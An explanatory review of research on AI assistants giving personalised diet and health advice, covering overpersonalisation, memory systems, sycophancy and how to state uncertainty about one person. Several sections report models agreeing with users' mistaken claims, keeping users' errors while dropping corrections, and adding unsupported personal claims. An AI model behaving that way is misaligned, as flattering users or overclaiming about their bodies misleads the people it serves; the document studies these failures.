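Individual experts agreed only fairly or moderately well, but their averaged scores were very reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula, used earlier for repeated glucose readings, shows how both can be true. If one expert's rating had a reliability of 0.5, the average of ten would reach about 0.91. So the ranking of the models is probably sound, but one dietitian's opinion of one reply is much less dependable.

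A low mark for personalisation is harder to interpret. A reply deserves one if it ignores a bowel disease that affects what the patient can safely eat, or if it suggests Western meals to someone who never cooks them. But a reply that told the patient with obesity that nobody can yet predict which diet will suit her body might also lose marks for being impersonal, while one that invented a reason why low-carbohydrate eating suits her could gain some. An expert who noticed the invention could lower the reply's accuracy score, but it would still raise the personalisation score.

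An earlier test by Agne and Gedrich has a related problem. They gave ChatGPT the diet, blood and gene data of 20 participants in the Food4Me trial and compared its advice with that of the trial's own algorithm. A close match would show that ChatGPT can reproduce a set of rules, but not that the advice suits the person, because in Food4Me itself the blood and gene data made no detectable difference to how much people's diets improved.

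In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Personalized, Biomarker-Based Health Intervention Recommendations*, Jarchow et al. (2025) built a benchmark for longevity advice using 25 invented people. One is a 52-year-old man with a body mass index of 27.5 and slightly raised fasting glucose, who wonders whether to try eating less. They varied the wording of each case to produce 1,000 test cases. A second AI model compared the answers with notes from medical experts and graded them on correctness, comprehensiveness, usefulness, ease of understanding and attention to safety.

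The comprehensiveness criterion checks whether a model used all aspects of the person's biomarker profile. That is sensible when every marker matters, but it could encourage a model to use irrelevant markers. The correctness criterion works against this by requiring medical evidence for each recommendation.

Jarchow et al. also added an irrelevant remark to half the cases. The 52-year-old mentions that his blood type is AB negative. No evidence supports matching diet to blood type, so a model that planned his meals around it would be overpersonalising. This is a clever test but an easy one, because the man also says that his diet doesn't seem much affected by his blood type. None of the five criteria specifically covers unsupported claims about a person's body.

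Reviews of the field also favour more personalisation. In *Generative AI in Precision Nutrition*, Abdur Rahman, Dedousis and colleagues (2026) found 21 studies that used generative AI for personalised nutrition, none published before 2024. Only four used biological information, and most systems worked from people's stated preferences. The reviewers see this as a gap and call for stronger models based on genes. Given the results of DIETFITS and POINTS, the gap may be a good thing. Tailoring advice to people's preferences, such as by suggesting cheap recipes without fish, is already useful.

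High marks from graders also don't guarantee that advice helps anyone. *When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025) reports a seven-week randomised trial with 81 people. The researchers added two language models to a rule-based chatbot, one to reword its messages and another, trained for the purpose, to give nutritional counselling. Both had done well in laboratory evaluation, but in the trial they brought no consistent benefit for diet, emotional well-being or engagement. The trial was small and dates from 2025, so it is weak evidence of what today's assistants could achieve, but unlike the other tests here, it measured what happened to users.

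None of these tests measured how often assistants overpersonalise diet advice by making claims about someone's body that the evidence doesn't support.

### What a profile does to an ordinary answer

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures a broader version of the problem, in which a model brings personal details into answers that don't need them. The researchers gave 13 models the same questions with and without a description of the user. The description covered ten traits, including age, job, income, physical health and mood. In some conditions the models also received notes from invented earlier conversations.

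Many of the questions had the same answer for everyone. When an invented retired police officer asked how gross domestic product differs from gross national product, Claude Haiku 4.5 explained the difference correctly, then added an odd but harmless comparison between economic statistics and crime statistics, "given your background". When an intern with little money asked what the time value of money is, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defined it, then explained why he should start saving part of his income now. Wang and colleagues use the term "advice inflation" for answers that turn a request for a fact into a personal plan.

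An AI judge scored how well each answer kept out irrelevant personal details, on a scale where 100 is best. The researchers also tested open-ended requests for advice. They collected the options that models suggested to 50 invented people, worked out which would be useful to each person, and measured what share of those useful options a reply included.

| Model | Keeping out irrelevant details: no profile | With profile | Useful options included: no profile | With profile |
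|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100 | 97.3 | 86.5% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 86.3 | 87.4% | 34.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 26.5 | 86.2% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4 | 10.7 | 71.3% | 37.0% |

On the first measure, the two OpenAI models mostly kept irrelevant details out of their answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro included them very often. All four models did much worse on the second measure when they were given a profile. Which options they dropped depended partly on the person's gender, age and physical health.

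The second result is more worrying for diet advice. If several diets would suit the user about equally well, naming only one gives her less choice and may suggest that the others are wrong for her. Some narrowing is reasonable, since a short list can be more useful than a long one. The measure also depends on an AI's judgment of what would be useful to each person, which human checkers agreed with about 84 per cent of the time.

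OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since these tests, so the figures may no longer hold for the assistants people use now.

### How an old note gets into a new answer

Because assistants with memory usually can't reread everything a user has written, a memory system extracts short notes from conversations and stores them. When the user asks something new, the system typically turns the question and the notes into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, finds the notes closest to the question, and adds them to the text the model reads before it answers.

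*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested each model with and without several memory systems, using 1,700 questions based on long conversation histories. It scored how well the models avoided irrelevant use of memories, excessive agreement and repetitive answers. With memory, overall scores fell by between 26.2 and 61.1 per cent. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old.

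Part of the problem is that memory systems almost always return something. When a question was unrelated to anything the user had discussed, they returned notes that were mostly only faintly relevant. On such questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory, 77.6 with a simple retrieval system, and 38.0 with MemU, a more complex system that summarises information about the user.

The model then gives the notes too much weight. Language models assign a numerical weight, called attention, to each piece of their input as they write. Hu and colleagues found that notes received more than twice as much attention as the user's question, even after allowing for length. This is consistent with the fall in scores, but it is weaker evidence because attention is an imperfect guide to what determines an answer.

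Filtering out notes that aren't similar to the question would not solve this. Hu and colleagues included "baiting" questions, which resemble something in the user's history but aren't about her. MemU returned notes that were very similar to these questions, and GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 99.6 without memory to 37.4 with it.

Suppose an assistant has stored one note that a user carries the common MTHFR variant and another that she takes warfarin, and she asks whether to eat more spinach. A system that selects notes by similarity may pick both, because both concern nutrients found in leafy vegetables. Only the warfarin should affect the answer, because spinach is rich in vitamin K, which counteracts the drug. Similarity shows only that two texts share a subject, so the model still has to work out whether a trait is an established effect modifier.

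### Profiles and agreement

Personal information can also make a model more likely to agree with the user when it shouldn't. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented users. Each message contained a claim that needed correction or qualification, and the researchers counted how often the models failed to provide it. When a one-paragraph profile of the user came directly before the message, the failure rate rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points.

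The rate of inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, but by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus compared with 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. Length alone did not explain the result either, because a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding slightly reduced the rate. When such a conversation came between the profile and the message, the increase over the baseline shrank to 2.4 points.

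The researchers invented these users and wrote each message to get a model to agree with that user. The study therefore shows how sensitive models are to a user's profile, but not how often they defer to real users.

Jain and colleagues collected real conversations from 38 students at American colleges, who used the study's chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks and sent about 90 messages each on average. They then gave five models personal stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models responded with or without access to a student's chat history, and the researchers measured how often they found no fault with the storyteller.

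A memory profile drawn from a student's conversations raised this kind of agreement by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, although Llama became more agreeable when given the conversations themselves. So the effect can occur with real users' data as well as invented users, but it doesn't always.

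### Keeping the mistake and losing the correction

Suppose a user tells an assistant that her genes mean she needs a low-carbohydrate diet, and the assistant explains that a large trial found no such link. If the memory system then stores only "needs a low-carbohydrate diet because of her genes", the assistant may base next month's answer on the mistaken claim.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested this kind of failure. They took questions with accepted answers from science, medicine and everyday morality, and generated conversations in which a user expressed a plausible misconception about each one. Later they put the question to a model, sometimes with the full conversation and sometimes with only the notes that a commercial memory system had kept. Their main measure was

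sycophancy rate = answers that switched to the user's mistake / questions the model got right with no history.

For GPT-5.2, the rate on science and medical questions was 1.1 per cent with the full conversation and between 2.6 and 3.7 per cent with the three memory systems. On moral questions it was 5.7 per cent with the full conversation, but 18.1 per cent with Zep, 34.3 with MemOS and 41.2 with Mem0.

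For the moral questions, Mem0 reduced a conversation of up to eight messages to an average of 1.3 notes, about 47 tokens in all (a token is a word or part of one). Bensal and colleagues traced much of the problem to this step, which tends to preserve what the user believed and drop what the assistant said in reply. When the assistant had criticised the misconception in the original conversation, Mem0's rate on moral questions was 42.1 per cent, hardly better than the 43.7 per cent after a supportive conversation. But if the user then admitted the mistake, the rate fell to 6.9 per cent, which suggests that Mem0 recorded a user's change of mind much better than an assistant's correction.

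Memory also helped when the user had been right. With accurate notes, models correctly answered about 40 per cent of the science and medical questions they had first got wrong. An assistant benefits in the same way from remembering that a user has coeliac disease.

It isn't clear which of the two results is the better guide to personal diet advice. Diet is a medical subject, which suggests a small effect. But the medical questions had definite answers that the model could usually give, and "which diet suits my body?" doesn't have one. With less knowledge to draw on, a model may rely more on what the user believes, as it did on moral questions. This is a guess, and the 41 per cent is not an estimate for nutrition.

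### What training rewards

A common explanation for sycophancy is that models learn it from human ratings. Developers show raters two replies, ask which is better, and train the model to produce more of the kind raters choose. If raters like replies that agree with them, the model will learn to agree.

The evidence for this is weaker than one might expect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human ratings, checking whether the preferred reply in each pair was more or less agreeable than the other. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, the preferred reply was more agreeable 35.5 per cent of the time and less agreeable 24.9 per cent of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three, the most common result was that the two replies were equally agreeable. The gap was often largest when the user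 was right and agreement was the correct response.

Raters differed most when a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote for the reply they like, raters favoured agreement by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values, raters leaned slightly against agreement.

Developers also use AI models to judge replies, which can introduce the problem by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for qualities such as supportiveness. The instructions for "user-centricity" rewarded replies that "treat the user as the authority on their own situation". A user is an authority on her tastes, symptoms and budget, but not on whether a gene variant changes her response to carbohydrate. A judge following that instruction could easily miss the difference.

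The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each of 20 such qualities. The model agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time when the instructions emphasised the quality and 36.9 per cent when they suppressed it. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked the 20 qualities because they seemed likely to cause problems. With 20 qualities picked at random, the effect went in both directions.

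These results concern agreement, but a model could also learn to overpersonalise if raters preferred exact answers, such as "eat 110 g of carbohydrate a day", to honest ones, such as "no one can tell you that from your genes". That seems plausible, since an exact plan looks more helpful, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't test it, so it remains only a possible cause until someone does.

### When a profile made no difference

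*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, March 2026) reports a more reassuring result. Kelley and Riedl gave nine models multiple-choice questions in philosophy and law, each with a message in which the user strongly endorsed a wrong answer. In half the tests, they added a description of the user. For eight of the nine models on the philosophy questions, and seven on the law questions, the description made no significant difference to how often the model accepted the wrong answer.

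On the philosophy questions, a user's confident wrong opinion lowered accuracy by an average of 14 percentage points without the description and 15 with it.

This conflicts less with the other studies than it appears to. Kelley and Riedl chose a description at random for each question, so it was unrelated to the question. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, profiles that didn't match the user's message also had little effect, and the rise came from profiles that matched. The format differs too. Kelley and Riedl's models had to answer these questions with a single letter, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded written replies, in which a model can go along with a claim by not objecting.

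The two studies that used the Reddit forum differ in a similar way. Kelley and Riedl found that a random description did not change how much blame the models assigned, but Jain and colleagues found that a profile based on someone's real conversations often made models less critical. Kelley and Riedl also rewrote the posts in neutral language, which removed some of the wording the posters used to plead their case.

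Kelley and Riedl gave models 250 open-ended questions asking for personal advice, with and without a description of the user, and had an AI judge compare the replies. The judge rated the personalised reply warmer in 66 per cent of pairs, but more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27 per cent. Both figures would have been about 50 per cent if the description had made no difference. The description seems to have made the models more likely to tell users that they were asking the wrong question.

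### Agreeing with her and overclaiming about her

Kelley and Riedl report that the models challenged people by offering a diagnosis based on their traits, so a model can challenge a user and still claim too much. The user with the DNA report asked for "the exact diet for my body", which assumes that such a diet can be found. A model that challenged this assumption would give her a better answer. But a model could also disagree with her and still overpersonalise, for example by telling her that carbohydrate isn't really her problem and that, given her personality and her genes, she needs a strict routine.

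Wrongly agreeing with a user and overclaiming about her body are different failures. An assistant does both if she insists that her genes call for a low-carbohydrate diet and it confirms this. If she only asks which diet her genes favour and it picks one, the claim is just as unsupported, but she has expressed no opinion for it to agree with. It could also overclaim by contradicting her, if she doubts that her genes matter and it insists that they do. An assistant that tells her she was right to shout at her trainer may be flattering her without saying anything about her body.

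The studies of sycophancy measured agreement, so it is an inference that the same causes also lead assistants to overpersonalise. A reasonable argument for it is that people who ask for an exact personal answer hope to get one, and an assistant inclined to please will be slow to disappoint them. Wang and colleagues' results also support the idea, since they show models bringing personal traits into answers even when the user has expressed no opinion on the matter. But most of those traits were things like jobs and moods, and the questions were often about finance or history. Researchers could test whether a DNA report has the same effect on the answer to a diet question by asking the question with and without the report and counting the unsupported claims.

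The best way to ask also depends on which explanation is right. If the main cause is a tendency to please users, learned in training, then a neutrally worded question should get a more careful answer. If the main cause is that models use whatever information they have, neutral wording won't help much, and the user would do better to leave out the DNA report.

### Reports of harm

In December 2026, Chatterjee and Rascoe reported in NPR's *People ask AI chatbots for diet advice* that the advice people with eating disorders may get from chatbots could make their conditions worse. They were right to say "could", because people who already restrict their food are more likely than others to look for diet advice. Even if many of them used chatbots heavily, that alone wouldn't show that the chatbots had made them ill.

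Someone with anorexia who is given a list of foods supposedly wrong for her body has another reason to stop eating them. Practical tailoring could also be dangerous, even if nothing in the advice is false. A calorie plan might fit her stated goal, schedule and tastes, but the goal is part of the illness. Knowing more about the user could make the answer safer here, because an assistant that knew about her eating disorder would have a good reason to refuse to set a calorie target and to encourage her to get help.

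Overpersonalised advice could also do less dramatic harm, for example if a chatbot repeated the false warnings about MTHFR and folic acid or told someone that her genes make exercise hard. Both risks are plausible, but neither example is a documented case of a chatbot causing harm.

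## How can an assistant express uncertainty about one person?

Suppose an assistant tells the user with the DNA report, "A low-carbohydrate diet may work better for you." The sentence sounds cautious, but "may" could refer to any of three doubts. The model may recall the research wrongly, the research may have the average wrong, or the user may differ from the average. Each doubt calls for a different sentence:

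- Recall: "I may have the figures from this trial wrong, so check them before you rely on them."
- The average: "The low-carbohydrate group lost 0.7 kg more, but the true difference could be anywhere from 0.2 kg less to 1.6 kg more."
- The person: "Even if that average is exactly right, it can't tell you how much you will lose."

An assistant can check its memory of a paper by looking it up, and a larger trial would give a more precise average (the figures above come from DIETFITS), but neither would show how the user's own weight will change. If she reads only "may", she could reasonably think a better model or a more detailed gene test would give her the answer.

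### A precise average and an unpredictable person

Research papers usually report a confidence interval, which shows how precisely the study measured an average. A prediction interval shows where the next person's result is likely to fall, and it is much wider.

Take the invented diet trial again, in which people on the diet lost 5 kg on average with a standard deviation of 6 kg, and suppose 400 people followed the diet. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average is

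5 ± 1.96 × 6 / √400 = 5 ± 0.6 kg,

or 4.4 to 5.6 kg. If the results follow a bell curve, the 95 per cent prediction interval for one new participant is

5 ± 1.96 × 6 × √(1 + 1/400) ≈ 5 ± 11.8 kg,

which runs from a gain of about 7 kg to a loss of about 17 kg. With 40,000 people on the diet, the confidence interval would shrink to ± 0.06 kg, but the prediction interval would hardly change.

If an assistant told the user to expect to lose "4.4 to 5.6 kg", it would badly mislead her even though it quoted the trial accurately, because only about 8 in 100 participants end up in that range. It could also misuse the wide interval by presenting it as the diet's effect on her weight, when it describes only her weight.

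Readers confuse confidence intervals with prediction intervals. In the experiments reported in *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects* (2020), people who saw confidence intervals overestimated a treatment's effect and were willing to pay more for it, compared with people who saw prediction intervals. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues conclude from three preregistered experiments that even experts mistake a precise average for a predictable individual outcome. They add that scientists have traditionally emphasized the precision of the average more than the variation in individual outcomes. A model trained on scientific papers will probably do the same unless its developers correct for it.

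### One patient and 59,400 models

An assistant could try to do better than a trial average by estimating a risk from the user's own traits. Barreñada and colleagues tested how stable such estimates are for ovarian tumours. They took the records of 1,122 patients who had surgery in Leuven, Belgium, and set aside 100 for testing. They used the rest to generate a large synthetic dataset, then trained models on it to estimate the chance that a tumour was malignant from six facts, such as age, tumour size and a blood marker.

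They distinguish three reasons why a model's estimate for one patient might be off:

- Estimation uncertainty arises because a model learns from a limited number of patients, and a different sample would give a slightly different model.
- Model uncertainty arises because researchers have to choose a type of model and decide how to use each piece of information.
- Applicability uncertainty arises because hospitals measure things differently and treat different populations.

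To see how much each matters, they combined 33 ways of building the model, 6 ways of defining or handling the data, and 3 hospitals into 594 versions. They trained each version once on each of 100 random samples, then ran all 59,400 resulting models on the same 100 patients. They then repeated this with larger samples.

| | Trained on 400 patients | Trained on 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Range of one patient's estimated risk, estimation uncertainty only | 22 points | 4 points |
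| Range of one patient's estimated risk, all three sources | 46 points | 39 points |
| Models that disagree with the majority about surgery, estimation uncertainty only | 6% | 1% |
| Models that disagree with the majority about surgery, all three sources | 12% | 11% |

The ranges are in percentage points, cover the middle 95 per cent of estimates, and are averages over the 100 patients. For one patient, the estimates covered almost the whole scale from 0 to 100 per cent. More data nearly eliminated estimation uncertainty but did little to reduce uncertainty from the other two sources.

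The models were good by the usual standard: given one patient with cancer and one without, they assigned the higher risk to the patient with cancer about 93 per cent of the time on average. Barreñada and colleagues think such models can still improve decisions across many patients. But they conclude that the estimate "is not personalized", because it describes a group. The decision that a doctor and patient base on it can be personalized.

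All three sources concern how well research has measured the risk in a group. Even if every model gave a risk of 20 per cent, nobody would yet know whether this patient was one of the 20 in 100 with cancer.

The size of the ranges is specific to this example. Malignancy was common, at 37 per cent, which makes the ranges wider than for a rare disease. But the team always used the same six facts, and choosing different ones would have added more disagreement. Choosing a diet is harder still, because nobody can observe how the user would have done on the diet she didn't follow, whereas surgeons can remove a tumour and find out what it was.

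Published intervals often leave out most of the uncertainty about one person. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, built from 500 patients. It gave one person a risk of 24 per cent, with an interval from about 8 to 58 per cent. Even that interval covers only estimation uncertainty. An assistant that replied "your risk is 24 per cent" would hide all of the uncertainty.

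### What a model's confidence refers to

A model is well calibrated if about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right. Most studies of calibration use questions with one correct answer, so they measure uncertainty about recall.

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. It then replaced the correct option in each question with "insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

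| Model | Correct answers | Average stated confidence | Chose "insufficient information" after the correct option was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 38% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 91% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 99% | 24% |

GPT-5's confidence matched its accuracy closely on the original questions, a clear improvement on GPT-4o. OpenAI has released newer models since.

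The test behind the low figures in the last column is a little unfair. Removing the correct option doesn't remove any information from the question, so "none of these" would have been more accurate than "insufficient information". GPT-5's average confidence did fall, to 69 per cent. It gave a wrong answer with high confidence on 19 per cent of these questions, compared with 43 per cent for GPT-4o.

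When Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings that clinical details might be incomplete, the models' confidence barely changed. GPT-5 was right to stay about as confident as before, because the questions themselves and the models' accuracy hadn't changed, though the researchers count the models' steady confidence as a failure.

Other health studies, mostly of older models, are less encouraging. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, from 2025, notes that models usually put their confidence between 80 and 100, often in multiples of five. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, from 2026, tested how well models explain scan reports to patients, and found almost no relationship between confidence and accuracy (a correlation of at most 0.124). Grok rated its confidence 10 out of 10 for 69 per cent of its answers.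 In one small example of personal details displacing evidence, adding the patient's age and medical history led a model to report a rib fracture that the scan report did not confirm. Because the models were given the scan reports, this study measures whether a model reads its source correctly, which is close to recall.

*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (2025) comes closer to uncertainty about one person, because it tested whether models noticed when a patient's notes did not settle the diagnosis. Five commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, were right 52 per cent of the time on average. A smaller model built for the task scored between 80 and 90 per cent, so the skill seems to be trainable. But another test may settle a diagnosis, while no test can yet predict what the diet user wants to know.

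*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) gives the example of job applicants with identical CVs, some of whom will do well and some of whom won't. A calibrated model should give the share who succeed, but studying the CV more closely won't show which applicants they are. Researchers could test an assistant's calibration on diets. If it predicts that 20 out of 100 people with certain traits will lose more than 10 kg, they can count how many do.

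That would check its predictions of outcomes, but not of individual responses, which nobody can observe. None of these studies shows that an assistant well calibrated on exam questions is also well calibrated about how far a person may differ from the average.

### Words, numbers and margins of error

Most people see a model's confidence only as words such as "may", "likely" and "often", whose meaning shifts with the subject. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews experiments in which people took the same expression to mean a higher chance when the event was common than when it was rare. When events were equally common, they took it to mean a higher chance if the consequences were severe. According to earlier work cited in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), models convert such words into numbers much as people do, but a model's prior estimate of whether the statement is true distorts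 the result.

Words such as "common" can lead people to greatly overestimate a probability. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 120 patients taking statins. Patients who read that a side effect was "common" estimated its chance at 34 per cent on average, while those given the equivalent number estimated it at 8 per cent. For "rare", the averages were 18 and 2 per cent. If an assistant writes that people with a certain gene variant "commonly" do better on less carbohydrate, a reader may think this is true of far more of them than the evidence supports.

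Expressing uncertainty in numbers also has problems. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* (Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025) reports parallel randomised trials in the United States and Norway. Participants read a summary of a real study on whether wearing glasses reduces the chance of catching COVID-19. Some versions described the weakness of the evidence in plain language, some in the formal terms that guideline writers use, and some not at all. Half the versions gave a margin of error. The researchers analysed answers from 995 people.

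When no margin of error was shown, plain language helped more Americans correctly judge how sure the evidence was, raising the share from 21 to 37 per cent. In Norway the share rose from 42 to 53 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The formal terms had no clear effect. Of the people who saw a margin of error, 73 per cent misread it. Showing one also made plain language less effective, because more readers concluded that the evidence was "very unsure" when it was only mixed.

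This trial measured how people reacted to uncertainty about the average. It suggests that an assistant should first say in plain words how good the evidence is, then give the interval to people who want it.

Readers in both countries found the plain-language version somewhat less helpful, and in Norway, adding a margin of error to either kind of wording lowered trust. Fewer people also said they would wear glasses during a surge of infections. The drop was about 20 percentage points among Americans who saw both a statement of uncertainty and a margin of error. Being less willing to wear glasses is a reasonable response to weak evidence, but the trial asked only about intentions, so it doesn't show that anyone made a better decision.

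Some patients want to know how uncertain their own estimate is. Riley and colleagues quote a relative of a patient with Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, whose consultant had given a "70% chance of survival". The relative later wondered how reliable that figure was, and thought knowing might have changed the treatment. The relative also accepted that others may not want this information. Riley and colleagues want models to calculate uncertainty every time but do not want doctors to present it to every patient.

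How much the uncertainty matters also depends on the decision. In one example, a man's estimated risk of prostate cancer is 0.5 per cent, with an interval from 0.1 to 10 per cent. An 85-year-old with several other illnesses might reasonably decline a biopsy, while a healthy 40-year-old might worry that his risk could be as high as 10 per cent and ask for more tests.

### Why a standard disclaimer does so little

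A user who reads "AI can make mistakes" learns that the model may be wrong, but not that even a perfectly accurate model couldn't pick her best diet.

A disclaimer also seems to do little for readers. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), people generally found advice credible despite a disclaimer, and they trusted medical and wellness text more than financial text. Moving the disclaimer or putting it in bold made no significant difference. People may have skipped the disclaimer, or read it and trusted the advice anyway, and trust ratings can't distinguish between the two.

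*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 500 people that compared a standard disclaimer with structured explanations of the risks. The explanations lowered trust, especially when they were about health, but did not make people more confident in deciding when to rely on the model. Lower trust only helps if people trust weak answers less than good ones. Someone who became equally suspicious of every answer might ignore a correct warning about warfarin as well as a made-up claim about her genes.

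Many models have largely stopped using medical disclaimers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found them in 26.3 per cent of answers to medical questions in 2022 and 0.97 per cent in 2025. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. Only 11 per cent included a statement that the model was not qualified to give medical advice, though the figure for Qwen 3.5 Plus was 91 per cent. Of all the answers, 85 per cent recommended seeing a professional.

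Referring the user to a professional is often good advice in mental health. As a reply to "which diet suits my genes?", it could mislead by implying that a dietitian would know. A dietitian can help the user with a medical condition or a plan she can keep to, but can't tell from a DNA report how she will respond to a diet either.

### What tailoring does to readers

Tailoring could help if it made an explanation easier to follow without changing its claims. *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 50 people who had no medical training. Each person read expert-written summaries of three medical studies. For three other studies, they asked a chatbot questions, then read a summary that a model had written around those questions.

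Comprehension scores averaged 9.83 with the tailored summaries and 9.03 with the expert ones, a difference of 0.80 (95 per cent interval 0.21 to 1.39). Twenty-seven people scored higher with the tailored summaries and 13 scored lower. But everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice may have raised the later scores. Asking questions may also teach people something, whatever they read next. The trial is therefore better evidence for the whole process of asking questions and reading than for tailoring alone.

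Readers also rated the tailored summaries higher on all nine measures of quality, including how faithful they seemed to the research. These ratings were unrelated to how much readers had understood. A user who says a tailored answer was clear may not have understood it better.

In a separate test, Chan and colleagues had five models write summaries with and without a profile of the reader, then checked the explanations the models added against passages from medical papers. With GPT-5.2, the passages supported 64 per cent of the added claims when there was no profile, 51 per cent when the profile was a list of the reader's traits, and 49 per cent when the same traits were written as a life story. The other four models also did worse with either kind of profile. An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, since the checker saw only five short passages per claim. But the drop is concerning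 because the models were asked to adapt only the explanation, not the medical advice.

*Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), examined trust and reliance over five consecutive days. Each day, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships. One group's chatbot received summaries of earlier sessions, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a control group's received no personal information.

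People noticed the personalisation, but they did not rate the personalised chatbots as more competent or useful. They also did not accept more of the impossible suggestions in a task designed to measure over-reliance. Those whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions may have accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions, but this came from an exploratory analysis and needs repeating. Ratings of competence and usefulness rose over the five days in all three groups, so repeated use affected them more than personalisation did.

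After the first session, people with personalised chatbots were less willing to take the advice than people without them. The memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet, so the cause may have been its instructions to personalise. The gap had narrowed by the end of the week.

These results are reassuring about trust, but the chatbots used what people had told them and had instructions not to speculate about other traits. Akbulut and colleagues did not test what happens when a chatbot makes the claims that matter most for diet advice, such as that someone's genes or glucose readings show what is best for her. They also didn't measure how well people understood the advice.

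### Wording that works, and what nobody has tested

The best-supported way to describe uncertain outcomes is to say how many people they affect. According to *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a 2026 review, statements such as "X out of 100 people like you" are consistently easier to understand than percentages. Drawings of 100 figures, with the affected ones coloured in, help further, including for people who struggle with numbers.

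With the invented diet trial, and again assuming bell curves, an assistant could write:

"Out of 100 people on this diet, about 20 lose more than 10 kg and about 20 lose nothing or gain weight. Out of 100 similar people who don't follow it, about 6 lose more than 10 kg and about 43 lose nothing or gain weight. Nobody can tell you in advance which of these people you would be."

Comparing people who follow the diet with people who don't shows that the diet helps, but the spread of results shows how little this tells one person about their own outcome. The answer doesn't need a margin of error. If the assistant left out the people who don't follow the diet, it would credit the diet with weight that dieters would have lost anyway.

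An assistant should be careful with the phrase "people like you", because it can imply the claim about the individual that the assistant is trying to avoid. Riley and colleagues suggest the wording "In a group of 100 individuals with the same characteristics as you", but these characteristics are only the few that the model uses. Naming them is more accurate, as in "out of 100 overweight adults without diabetes". The user can then see that the figure doesn't take her genes into account.

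Counting also helps when two diets are nearly equal. The DIETFITS results imply a standard deviation in weight change of about 6 kg in each group. If people were paired at random, one from each group, the low-carbohydrate dieter would have lost more in about 53 out of 100 pairs. This shows how little the choice between the two diets mattered on average. It doesn't mean that 53 per cent of people do better on low-carbohydrate diets, because each pair compares two different people.

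The assistant should use the same denominator for every chance it gives. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues) found that writing a chance as "1 in X" changes how likely it seems. The assistant should also say what each number measures. "I'm 90 per cent sure" might refer to the model's memory of a trial, but a hopeful reader could take it as a 90 per cent chance that the diet will work for her.

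Much of this evidence comes from leaflets and decision aids, not from conversations with an assistant. Ancker and colleagues say that the evidence is far stronger on how numbers change people's perceptions than on whether they change behaviour. *Communicating health risk in chronic kidney disease*, a review, found no study that tested how to present personalised risk estimates or whether they improve patients' understanding.

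No experiment described here has compared using a single "may" with using separate sentences to express uncertainty about recall, the average and the person. Researchers could give people the same diet answer in one wording or the other, then ask what they think a better model or another DNA test could tell them, and whether they would pay for either.

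## What should an assistant say when the evidence gives only an average?

The user with the DNA report still has to decide what to eat, however carefully the assistant words its uncertainty. Suppose she is a healthy adult and the trials show only how two diets compare on average. People disagree about how far the assistant should go in advising her.

The most cautious reply is to refer her to a doctor or dietitian, who can examine her, order tests, notice something she left out and take responsibility for the advice. A referral is often right for someone with symptoms, a diagnosis or a prescription. For a healthy adult, it mostly passes the question to another person who can't answer it, and she may have to pay for the appointment.

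An assistant could instead give only general information, describing both diets and the trial results, and leave the choice to her. That reply could be accurate, and she knows her own tastes best. But choosing is the hardest part, and she asked for help with it. Without that help, she might pick whichever diet sounds more like her DNA report.

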